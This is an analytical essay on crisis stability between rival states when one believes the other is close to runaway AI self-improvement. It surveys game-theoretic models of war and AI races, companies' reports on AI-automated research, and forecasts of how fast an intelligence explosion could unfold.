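# Crisis stability when a rival is believed close to runaway AI self-improvement

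## What a crisis over runaway AI progress would be

A crisis over runaway AI progress is a confrontation that could follow if one government concluded that another was weeks or months away from AI systems that improve themselves too fast for anyone else to keep up. No such crisis has happened yet. Most writing on the subject concerns a possible one between the United States and China.

In a typical case, intelligence officials tell a president that AI systems do most of a rival country's AI research. They say that each model helps build the next, that the gaps between models are getting shorter, and that within weeks the rival's lead may be too large to close. They are fairly sure but not certain. The president has to decide how to respond. If the rival's leaders notice that the president is considering a response, they also have to decide what to do.

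### Stability and attack

Nuclear strategists would first ask about crisis stability, the condition in which neither side gains by attacking first or fears that the other will. Between nuclear powers, it depends mostly on second-strike forces, which are nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate. A government that cannot destroy its rival's second-strike force has little to gain from attacking first.

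Stability in peacetime competition, by contrast, depends on whether either side has a reason to build more weapons or build them faster. A rivalry can be unstable in this sense and still be fairly safe in a crisis. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union held tens of thousands of warheads between them and kept modernizing, but each also had submarines that the other could not reliably find. Two countries with a dozen missiles each, all parked in the open, might feel no urge to build more, yet each would have a strong reason to fire first once a serious quarrel began. The AI rivalry of 2026 is a hard-fought peacetime competition that would become a crisis if a government came to think it had a deadline.

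A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger, when the rival is not about to attack. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the United States "seriously pondered" one against China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. A preemptive attack is launched because the rival is thought to be about to attack. The usual example is Israel's strike on Egypt's airfields in June 1967, although historians still argue over whether Egypt was about to attack.

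If the president in the case above bombed the rival's data centres, the attack would be preventive, because the rival is training a model and not fuelling missiles. But if the rival's leaders learned of the plan, they would have grounds for a preemptive attack on the president's forces, and the president's generals would know it. In this way, a dispute about computer research can become an ordinary nuclear crisis that neither government wanted.

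### What the worried government is afraid of

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. Definitions differ on how capable the system must be. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) define it as a system at least as good as the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks, and they note that a few people think AGI has already arrived. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. Nobody has built it, and some researchers doubt that anybody will soon.

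An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI ability that occurs when AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. A model writes code, runs experiments and finds a better way to train models. Its successor does the same work better and faster, and the cycle repeats. AI companies usually call this recursive self-improvement. The loop could also extend to the design of AI chips and the factories that make them. Its speed is limited because experiments need computing power, which AI cannot add quickly, and because speeding up one part of a process tends to move the delay to another. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that once Claude was producing much more code, the staff who review code became the bottleneck.

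Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training a leading model takes a vast data centre, but the weights are stored as files, and a thief who copies them needs only enough chips to run the model.

The main fear in such a crisis is that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all other states and keep that position. Hendrycks and colleagues use "strategic monopoly" in much the same sense. They distinguish it from what they call subnuclear dominance, in which a state with, say, an AI-built cyberweapon could coerce its opponents but would still have to respect their nuclear weapons. To gain a monopoly, the leading state would have to find its rivals' submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defence that let nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such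 efforts even if a superintelligence were behind them, and Rendall and colleagues report the argument without taking it as settled. Governments can still be afraid while the question is open, since even a one-in-ten chance of losing its deterrent would worry a defence ministry.

### How much AI research AI does in late 2026

By the companies' own accounts, AI now does a large part of the labour of AI research, and people still direct it.

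As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the company's tests are more informative than the volume of code. In one of them, Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about fifty-two-fold by April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

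The models are weaker at judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed its models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how things had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time. But on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Anthropic said of full recursive self-improvement, "We are not there yet." In September it said that Claude leads 26% of its model research and development. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), "leads" means that Claude can do most of a given task from a high-level prompt while people supervise.

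OpenAI describes a similar division of labour in *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September. The company announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday (an agent is an AI system that works through a task on its own). People still set the priorities, and in the preceding six months they had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports newer OpenAI figures, in which agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own but failed 75% of complex coding tasks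 on the systems that run trained models.

None of this measures how much faster the models themselves are improving. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, studied that question at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. A doubling that comes mostly from AI could be the early part of an intelligence explosion or a one-time gain from good tools, and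 a few months of data cannot show which.

The strongest public models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are Chinese and some months behind. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If a crisis began with today's standings, China's president would therefore more likely be the alarmed one than America's, though American writers on the subject tend to picture it otherwise. A secret Chinese project, or the theft of an American model, could alarm an American president in the same way.

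### Why belief is enough

The crisis requires a government to believe that an intelligence explosion is coming, whether or not one is. The rival could be years away, or stuck, and the president would face the same choices that week. If a rival really were on the brink but foreign leaders dismissed the warnings as science fiction, there would be no crisis, though those leaders would be badly surprised later. Rendall and colleagues think such a dismissal is quite likely for now.

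Governments will find it hard to judge how close a rival is to runaway self-improvement. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and tests of its abilities are imprecise. Anthropic says training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Companies also use the term "recursive self-improvement" differently. ABC News found that some use it whenever AI gives any help in improving a model, and others only when AI does the whole job without people. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* reports that Google DeepMind credits recursive self-improvement for the progress of its Gemini models. A foreign analyst could read that as a remark about useful coding tools or as a warning of runaway progress.

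METR's work at Anthropic illustrates how hard it is to judge a developer's progress, even with far better access than a spy could count on. Anthropic invited METR in, shared internal data and let it interview staff. Much of the evidence still had several plausible readings, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes significant uncertainty among both its own researchers and Anthropic's. Outsiders cannot check the conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.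 If a company and its invited reviewers can differ over whether it has crossed its own threshold, a foreign intelligence service will probably be worse at judging how far the company has progressed.

A rival government that is not close to an intelligence explosion has no easy way to prove it, short of opening its data centres. It may not even know that anyone suspects it, in which case the other country's alerts and threats would seem unprovoked. Rendall and colleagues make a related point about nuclear forces, that fear of a first strike can leave states quick to fire even when the fear is unjustified.

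### The choices

A government that believes the report can do roughly seven things.

- Wait. It keeps watching, in the hope that the report is wrong or that the rival's lead will not last. Some analysts expect espionage to wear away any lead. If the report is right, most of the other choices get worse with every week.
- Race. It gives its own developers more chips, money and staff, and perhaps lets them skip safety tests. This takes time, which is what the president in the case above does not have.
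- Steal the rival's model weights. That could close the gap at a stroke, until the rival trains its next model.
- Threaten to disable the rival's project unless it stops. Hendrycks and colleagues want to build a standing deterrent on such threats, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.
- Sabotage the project in secret, for instance with a cyberattack that spoils a training run. It is unclear whether cyberattacks would do enough damage.
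- Strike the data centres openly, with missiles or aircraft.
- Negotiate a slowdown or a pause. Each side would need to verify that the other had really stopped, perhaps through challenge inspections, which are inspections at short notice that one state demands because it suspects another of a breach.

A strike seems the least likely of these. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either starting a war with the other over what looks like harmless research. But they do not rule it out. The United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it could plainly see an intelligence explosion under way.

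Governments can also do several of these things at once. A president might open talks while hackers gain access to the rival's data centres in case the talks fail. If the rival finds the hackers, it has to guess whether they are a precaution or the start of an attack.

### Where the evidence comes from

No such crisis has happened, so there is no record of how often they end in war. The available evidence is indirect. Game theorists have formally modelled when a state attacks, races or holds back. The reasoning in these models is exact, but the results are only as good as the assumptions. Forecasters have estimated how long an intelligence explosion would take, and so how long leaders would have to think. Strategists have argued over threats and sabotage, mostly by analogy with nuclear weapons. Historians can describe decisions that governments made about secret weapons programmes, including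 some bad misjudgements, though a reactor or an enrichment plant is easier to find and bomb than a set of files.

Crises of this kind have also been simulated. In a tabletop exercise, players take official roles and discuss their response to a scripted crisis; in a war game, their decisions change what happens next, usually with opposing sides. Time's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris whose twelve players included former government officials. About an hour in, the American team cut off all chip exports to China, and the moderator raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan. Neither team had AGI, but both were acting on the belief that whoever got it first would gain enormous power. A dozen players may not behave as a cabinet would, and researchers have studied this problem for war games in general.

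The most direct material is recent. Since 2025, frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have had disputes with governments and security failures of their own. These show how some of the likely participants in a crisis behave under milder pressure. Security researchers have examined how a state might steal a leading model and whether the victim would notice. Others are working on how to check that a data centre has stopped training. This is still largely a research problem, and a president with only a few weeks to act would want a working method to exist already.

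## Formal models: when a state attacks, races or holds back

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A formal model of a crisis names the players, lists what each can do and puts a number on every outcome. The theorist then looks for stable combinations of choices, called Nash equilibria, in which no player could do better by changing course alone. Nobody can measure the numbers for a crisis over AI, but the models are still useful because they show how much a conclusion changes when an assumption changes. Several disputes about AI races are about the size of one or two numbers.

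Political scientists modelled when states attack each other long before governments took superintelligence seriously, but their models don't include a technology race. Since 2016, philosophers, economists and policy analysts have modelled the race to advanced AI, usually without giving either side the option of attacking. A government in a real crisis would have to make decisions about racing and attacking at the same time.

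### Fear of a first strike

The American economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of an unstable crisis in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). An armed householder comes face to face with an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may suspect that the other is about to. Each also knows that the other may suspect him, which gives him a further reason to fire first. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

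Theorists disagree over whether such fear can start a war by itself. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon points out that if neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful rival, they have only a coordination problem, which talking ought to solve. He also cites the political scientist Robert Powell's 1989 argument that Schelling's spiral does not arise between rational adversaries.

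A real advantage to striking first is harder to resolve through talks. Fearon imagines two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings do not help, because a gunslinger who has been killed cannot punish the other for breaking a promise. Fearon shows that no peaceful division of the stakes can hold if striking first, rather than second, raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined losses from fighting, measured as a share of the stakes. Suppose a state wins 70% of the time if it attacks first and 30% if its rival does, a gap of 0.4. If each side would lose 0.15 from fighting, the total of 0.3 is smaller than the gap, so no peaceful division can hold. If each would lose 0.3, the total of 0.6 is larger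 than the gap, and some divisions can hold.

This condition is very far from holding between nuclear powers with second-strike forces, unless their leaders come to believe that AI is about to expose those forces. Fearon doubts that pure preemption has caused many wars and thinks the wish to stop a rival's rise has mattered more. He does not find European leaders reasoning preemptively even in July 1914, when they had extreme views about the value of attacking first.

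### Private information and promises that cannot bind

War destroys things that the two sides could otherwise have shared, so there is nearly always some bargain that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon finds two main reasons why rational leaders would fail to reach it.

One cause of war is private information, together with a motive to lie about it. In 1904 Russian leaders believed they could almost certainly beat Japan. Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. The Japanese knew their own army's quality and had better intelligence about Russian weaknesses, but they could not correct the Russians' mistake. The Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining in detail how Japan planned to win would have helped them prepare. A country with a new AI-built cyberweapon would be in a similar position, since a demonstration would show the rival which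 vulnerability to fix.

A government can also issue a warning it does not mean, so its rival may not believe it. In July 1914 Russia told Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". To be believed, a government has to take a step that a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising troops, and that step can cause the war it was meant to prevent.

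The other reason is the commitment problem, in which a state cannot credibly promise not to use power it will hold later. Suppose both governments agree on who is stronger today and who will be stronger next year. The rising state wants to avoid a war now and would gladly promise to be generous later. But once it is stronger it will have every reason to demand more, and no court can hold it to its promise. In Fearon's account the declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept", and it may attack even if it is sure that the rival would never attack it. In an AI crisis, a worried president may likewise attack because the other country's leaders will be able to dictate terms, even without thinking they are aggressive.

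The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's reasons for war, private information and the commitment problem, to superintelligence and argues that the commitment problem is more dangerous. That seems right for a crisis with a deadline. Better intelligence and franker talks can reduce private information, but they can't make a rival keep a promise it will later have no reason to keep.

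Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that learning more about a rival can lead to war. In the late 1930s Britain kept making concessions while it was unsure what Hitler wanted, and went to war as it became more certain that it could not satisfy him. Similarly, if spies confirmed that a rival was about to achieve runaway self-improvement, a state would lose its main argument for waiting.

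Powell's central result is that a large, fast shift in power can cause war even when both sides know everything. War becomes unavoidable when the rising state's prospects improve, from one period to the next, by more than the bargaining surplus, which is whatever remains after each side has received as much as it could get by fighting. In his simplest version, with states that care a great deal about the future, this happens if

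Δ × (1 − d) > d

where Δ is the rise in one side's chance of winning and d is the share of the stakes that war destroys. If war destroys 20%, a shift of more than 25 percentage points leads to war. If it destroys half, the shift would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible. So on Powell's arithmetic no rise in a rival's power, however sudden, justifies a war that ruins most of what the two sides are fighting over.

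Powell shows that the same condition covers preemption, because a state that declines to strike first gives its rival the advantage of striking first. It also covers bargaining over things that are themselves sources of power. His examples are Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights; advanced chips would be a modern example. Fearon had found that a series of concessions need not end in war if each one shifts the balance of power only a little. Powell adds that a large enough shift at some point in the series does lead to war. The risk of war therefore depends heavily on whether AI adds to military power gradually or in one leap.

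### A worked example

Suppose two states share a prize worth 1 a year for ten years, and the winner of a war takes all of it for the remaining years. One state is declining, and its chance of winning a war falls from 50% today to 10% after the first year. A war reduces its payoff by 2, whether it wins or loses.

If a state fights now, it has a 50% chance of winning a prize worth 10, for an expected value of 5. Subtracting the cost of fighting, which is 2, leaves 3.

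If the declining state waits, the most it can get in the first year is that year's whole prize, worth 1. After that it is much weaker, and a war over the remaining nine years would bring it 10% of 9, or 0.9, minus the 2 it would lose by fighting, which is −1.1. The rising state knows that its rival would rather accept nothing than fight, so it offers nothing. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1, and the declining state attacks.

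War leaves both sides worse off. If the rising state also loses 2 by fighting, each side ends up with 3 of the 10 they had to share. An agreement that gave the declining state 0.4 a year for the whole decade would leave it with 4 and its rival with 6. But the rising state can break the agreement after the first year, and the declining state's threat to fight will not deter it, because war would then be worth −1.1 to the declining state.

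If war costs the declining state 6, fighting now yields 5 − 6, or −1. Waiting cannot yield less than 0, so the state waits, even though it knows it will soon be at its rival's mercy. The dividing line is a cost of 4, where fighting and waiting are both worth 1.

The speed of the decline also matters. Suppose the cost is again 2, but the odds fall evenly from 50% in the first year to 10% in the tenth. In the second year the declining state would still have about a 46% chance of winning, and fighting would be worth about 2.1 to it. The rising state has to leave it at least that much or face a war, so waiting at the start can be worth up to 3.1, slightly more than the 3 from fighting. Waiting can also be better than fighting in the later years, so a gradual decline to the same low point need not lead to war.

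This calculation follows Fearon in letting the rising state set the terms, an assumption that is open to some doubt. In Powell's version the declining state makes the offers. The rising state could then expect 8.1 from a war after the first year, minus its own cost of 2, so it would settle for 6.1. The declining state would keep 2.9 of the remaining 9, waiting would be worth up to 3.9 to it, and there would be no war. In this version war is certain only if the two sides' costs add up to less than 3.1, the amount by which the rising state's winnings from a war grow in a year (from 5 to 8.1). A government that feared superintelligence would probably assume that its rival would set the terms, which makes an attack look better.

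### When the government is unsure

The example gives the declining state perfect knowledge of what is coming. The president in a real crisis would have an intelligence report and some doubts about it. A simple rule adds the doubt. An attack pays only if

q × s × L > C

q is the probability the government assigns to the rival being close to an intelligence explosion, and s is the probability that an attack would stop it. L is the loss from being overtaken. C is the harm the government would suffer from attacking, including the risk of escalation, even if the report was wrong.

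If L is 100, s is 0.5 and C is 20, the attack is worthwhile when q × 50 is more than 20, so the threshold for q is 0.4. If C is 60, q would have to be 1.2, and since a probability can't exceed 1, no report could justify the attack. C might consist of 5 for the strike itself and its ordinary consequences, plus the chance of a nuclear war multiplied by the harm it would do. If that harm is 300, a 5% chance of nuclear war brings C to 20 and a chance of a little over 18% brings it to 60, and a president's advisers could easily disagree by that much.

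With a threshold of 0.4, a government can follow the rule exactly and still usually be wrong. If its beliefs are well calibrated and it attacks whenever it puts the probability that its rival is close at 0.45, the rival will not have been close in more than half of cases.

A government that waits for better evidence may lose the chance to act on it. Suppose that q and s are both 0.5 today, so that attacking has an expected benefit of 25 and a downside of 20. A month later, stronger evidence has raised q to 0.7, but the rival has copied its model weights to other sites and s has dropped to 0.25. The expected benefit is now 17.5, so attacking is no longer worthwhile even though the government is surer of the danger. A leader who foresees this may attack while the evidence is still weak.

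L is as uncertain as q. Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the American research organisation RAND. He says a disarming strike would need a huge number of things to go right the first time, with no realistic test beforehand. Even against a perfect missile defence, a threatened state might smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities. If he is right, being overtaken would be bad but survivable. If L is 30 and s is still 0.5, then under the rule above an attack can gain at most 15, which is less than its cost of 20. Karl Mueller notes in the same collection that whether a state attacks still depends on what its leaders believe.

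### Models of the race

Researchers model AI races to explain why states would speed up development when they know it is dangerous. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) describe two identical countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one country will build AGI, and it receives a payoff of A while the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x, which is less than 50%. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c to account for the added danger.

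Against a rival at the baseline pace, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The gain is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), and it brings on the cost c. If

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

the game is a prisoner's dilemma: each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if neither had. If the left side is smaller than c, the game becomes a coordination game, in which joint restraint is also stable. With A at 10, B at 2 and x at 0.25, the gain from accelerating is 2, and a country's expected payoffs are as follows.

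| Own pace | Rival's pace | Payoff if c = 1 | Payoff if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 7 | 5 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 3 | 1 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 5 | 3 |

In both columns, a country's best response to a rival that accelerates is to accelerate too. This is because Abraham and colleagues assume that one reckless country is enough to impose the full cost c, so holding back after the rival has sped up does not improve safety. Restraint would look better if a second reckless country added to the danger, and they list that change among the extensions their model needs.

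Abraham and colleagues also let the game run for many rounds, with some chance in each that AGI arrives. Countries now earn ordinary returns from AI while they wait, and restraint can last if the returns from joint restraint beat those from racing ahead alone. If c is 1 and joint restraint earns 0.5 more per round than accelerating alone, countries that choose one pace and keep to it will hold back only while the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below one in three. The model keeps that chance fixed. In a crisis, leaders would suddenly believe it had risen, so an understanding that had worked for years could fail just when it was needed. If c is 3, the effect reverses, and leaders who fear the technology more than they want to win find restraint easier as AGI gets closer.

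*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the crisis more directly, because it lets the United States and China sabotage each other. Cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but the game is again a prisoner's dilemma, and both choose sabotage. Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. The effect of repeated play is surprising, since it can support cooperation in Abraham and colleagues' model. As in the RAND dilemma, the size of the shared danger determines the outcome. Cooperation, in the form of agreements against proliferation, becomes possible only after Root adds dangers that build up for both sides, such as misuse and AI systems that do not do what their makers intend.

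Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think this danger is already large enough. They accept, for the sake of argument, the usual premises for racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states understand this. If so, they argue, a race is likely to provoke war and to produce a system nobody can control, and even a controlled system would put so much power in a few hands that American democracy might not survive an American victory. In their model, each of two states gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table fits their description only if the column player's payoff comes first.) This is a trust dilemma, in which each state wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races.

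With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival will do the same is at least one-ninth, so a state could hold back even if it strongly suspected that the rival would race. But that threshold depends on setting the value of winning alone at 2. If the value is 9, the chance has to be at least one-half, and if it is above 10, the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman argue for the low value, but a president who believed that American engineers could control a superintelligence would reject it.

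They also describe how a state that fears for its own survival might reason. In their example, the United States believes it has a 90% chance of controlling superintelligence, so building one carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. It also believes there is a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not, which it considers as bad as the catastrophe. It therefore builds, because that is the smaller risk. Reports of Chinese progress would strengthen its reasons to build, and evidence of Chinese restraint could reverse the decision.

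*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) starts from a similar situation but reaches a bleaker conclusion. It models the race as a timing problem, using economists' methods for valuing the right to delay an investment. Uncertainty normally makes delay attractive, but in this model the winner takes nearly everything and the follower faces certain doom, so states rush ahead even when the shared risk of catastrophe is severe. The paper calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region". This result depends on the assumption about the follower, and the region disappears if the winner commits in advance to sharing enough of the prize. In this model, verification slows the race during development but makes the last stage less stable, which is when one side might break out and a crisis would happen.

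The model in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues' *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) quantifies how afraid states would have to be. Two states, one of which may be ahead, each either pause or race towards superintelligence. A winner that paused to make its system safe runs no risk of catastrophe, while one that raced runs a 15% risk, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 0 if the winner takes all. The harm to each state from a catastrophe is C, measured relative to the value of a safe win.

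When the two states are level and the winner takes all, the paper's formulas give two thresholds, using its standard setting for how uncertain the contest is. A joint pause is stable once C reaches about 1.6, meaning that losing control is 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. Pausing while the rival races makes sense only once C reaches about 8.9. Between those thresholds, a joint pause and a race are both stable, and each state does what it expects the other to do. Leaders who take human extinction seriously might well put C above 8.9, while those who think the danger is mostly talk would put it below 1.6 and race.

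A country with a clear lead is willing to pause at a lower C than its rival. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, it is willing to pause alone once C reaches about 1.4, but the laggard will keep racing against a paused leader until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses, but its restraint does not calm the laggard, which tries to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome Subversion.

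More uncertainty makes pausing easier in this model. Doubling the uncertainty setting lowers the thresholds for level states to about 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe this as uncertainty over whether superintelligence is possible, but somebody always wins in their formula, so the setting actually measures how much a sprint improves a state's odds. They also argue that governments' estimates of C are rising, but they rely mostly on open letters, polls and summits from 2023 and 2024, which are weak evidence of what a president would think in a crisis. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. The algebra is correct, but this affiliation is a reason to examine the 15% closely.

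Researchers have also modelled whether rivals are safer when they know more about each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams that each choose how much care to take, where care slows them down. The team with the best combination of skill and haste wins. If its system is safe, the winner receives the most, and the others receive less the more the teams dislike each other. If there is a disaster, everyone receives nothing. The teams are more dangerous when they know one another's abilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind can work out how much care it must give up to win, while a team without this information has less reason to give up so much. The result depends on the assumption that taking less care reliably makes a team faster. In 2024, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager studied the same question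 for races between states, and Abraham and colleagues cite their work as evidence that changing what rivals know can promote cooperation. According to Roussel and colleagues, both studies support the view that rivals are most tempted to take less care when they are nearly level.

In Fearon's model of war, private information makes fighting more likely, which suggests that rivals should tell each other more. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, teams become more reckless when they know more. Both can be true because the kind of knowledge matters. A state that learns its rival is level with it has more reason to rush. If it instead sees proof that the rival has stopped a training run, it has less reason to rush or to attack.

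### What the models leave out

Nearly all of these models have two players. A real crisis would also involve frontier developers, allies and other nuclear powers. Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams tends to raise the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments steer their companies, but in the United States, companies own the AI models and decide when to train them. A president might therefore be unable to carry out a pause that both governments wanted.

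The models also assume that everyone can tell what counts as attacking, racing or being close to an intelligence explosion. *Q* in the rule above is the chance that the rival is close to one, but there is no agreed marker of progress, and a rival could stay just short of any line a government drew. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, objects to plans to attack AI projects on the grounds that there is "no obvious threshold at which to launch an attack". An unclear threshold may restrain a cautious government, which never finds the moment to strike, but it may also frighten the rival, which cannot tell what it has to avoid.

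Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards. A crisis could well start because the countries see them differently, and the model's stable outcomes don't describe what they would do in that case.

Finally, leaders may not calculate the odds and stakes. They get tired and angry, and some would refuse to put a number on the loss of a city. Those who do calculate may be pursuing something other than the national interest. Powell sketches a model in which war improves the ruling faction's chance of staying in power. That faction may then choose a war that leaves the country poorer, because it expects to control more of what is left. A president who was sure to lose office if a rival won the AI race, but might keep it after a successful strike, could attack at odds that the country as a whole would have good reason to refuse.

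## Forecasts: how much time leaders would have

In Powell's model of war, a sudden shift in power is more dangerous than a gradual one of the same size. In an AI crisis, the speed of the shift would depend on how fast AI improves once it does most AI research. Most forecasters who take an intelligence explosion seriously expect it to last months or longer, though they think those months could bring many years' worth of progress. Sceptics doubt it would happen at all.

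### How fast an explosion could go

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three loops through which AI could speed up its own improvement. AI could write better software for training and running models, design better chips, or (with robots) build more chips. Each loop has a built-in delay, because training a leading model takes about three months, producing a large stock of new chips takes many months, and building new chip factories takes years. Davidson and colleagues therefore think that a leap to superintelligence within days, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed in 2014, is now very unlikely. In a model they cite, the transition still takes months even with very aggressive settings.

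Whether progress would keep accelerating depends on the returns to research. If doubling the research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI software, each advance comes sooner than the last. The forecasters' central estimate is 1.2 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of effort, but the range runs from 0.4 to 3.6, so progress could accelerate or fizzle out. They put the chance of acceleration at about 50% for software alone, 75% if AI also designs the chips and 90% if it builds them too. These odds leave out regulation and conflict, both of which a crisis could bring.

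The software loop would give foreign governments the least warning, because it needs no new factories. Davidson and colleagues expect a software-driven explosion to begin in the United States, where most of the chips are, and think software could improve about a trillionfold before reaching physical limits. An explosion that depended on building more chips would start slowly, and foreign governments could watch the construction by satellite. It would favour countries that can expand their industry quickly, such as China.

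Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studies the most extreme kind of growth, in which ability heads towards infinity by a fixed date. In an old example from Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, with speed becoming infinite after four years. Ord proves that such a runaway requires the generation time, the time each round of improvement takes, to shrink towards zero fast enough. Training runs and chip production make that unlikely. Ord thinks a more plausible path is a period of accelerating growth, then a very fast but steady rate, and finally a plateau.

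This is only mildly reassuring, because if AI made research ten times faster and the pace then held steady, each year would still bring a decade of progress. Ord also shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about what comes next. For example, an ability score that grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after would look like an explosion, but the same pattern could continue forever without becoming one. Ord suggests that governments require companies to report their generation times. Those figures might be more useful to a foreign intelligence service than any test score.

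### When it might begin

METR's estimate in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before led several forecasters to bring their dates forward. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why this doubling may mean that researchers work about ten times faster. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power, so if only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve roughly two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times the labour. The tenfold estimate also allows for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported a factor of twelve. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study,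 says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Four days later, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By then, roughly, a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human team without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

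The group's forecasts for the superhuman researcher differ by more than a year depending on the method, although all the methods rely heavily on data from one company. Extending the recent trend in the models' research judgement gives July or September 2027. The forecast is mid-2028 when based on staff members' own estimates of how much AI helps them. The group's main model, restricted to runs that match the speed-up METR found, gives a median of February 2027.

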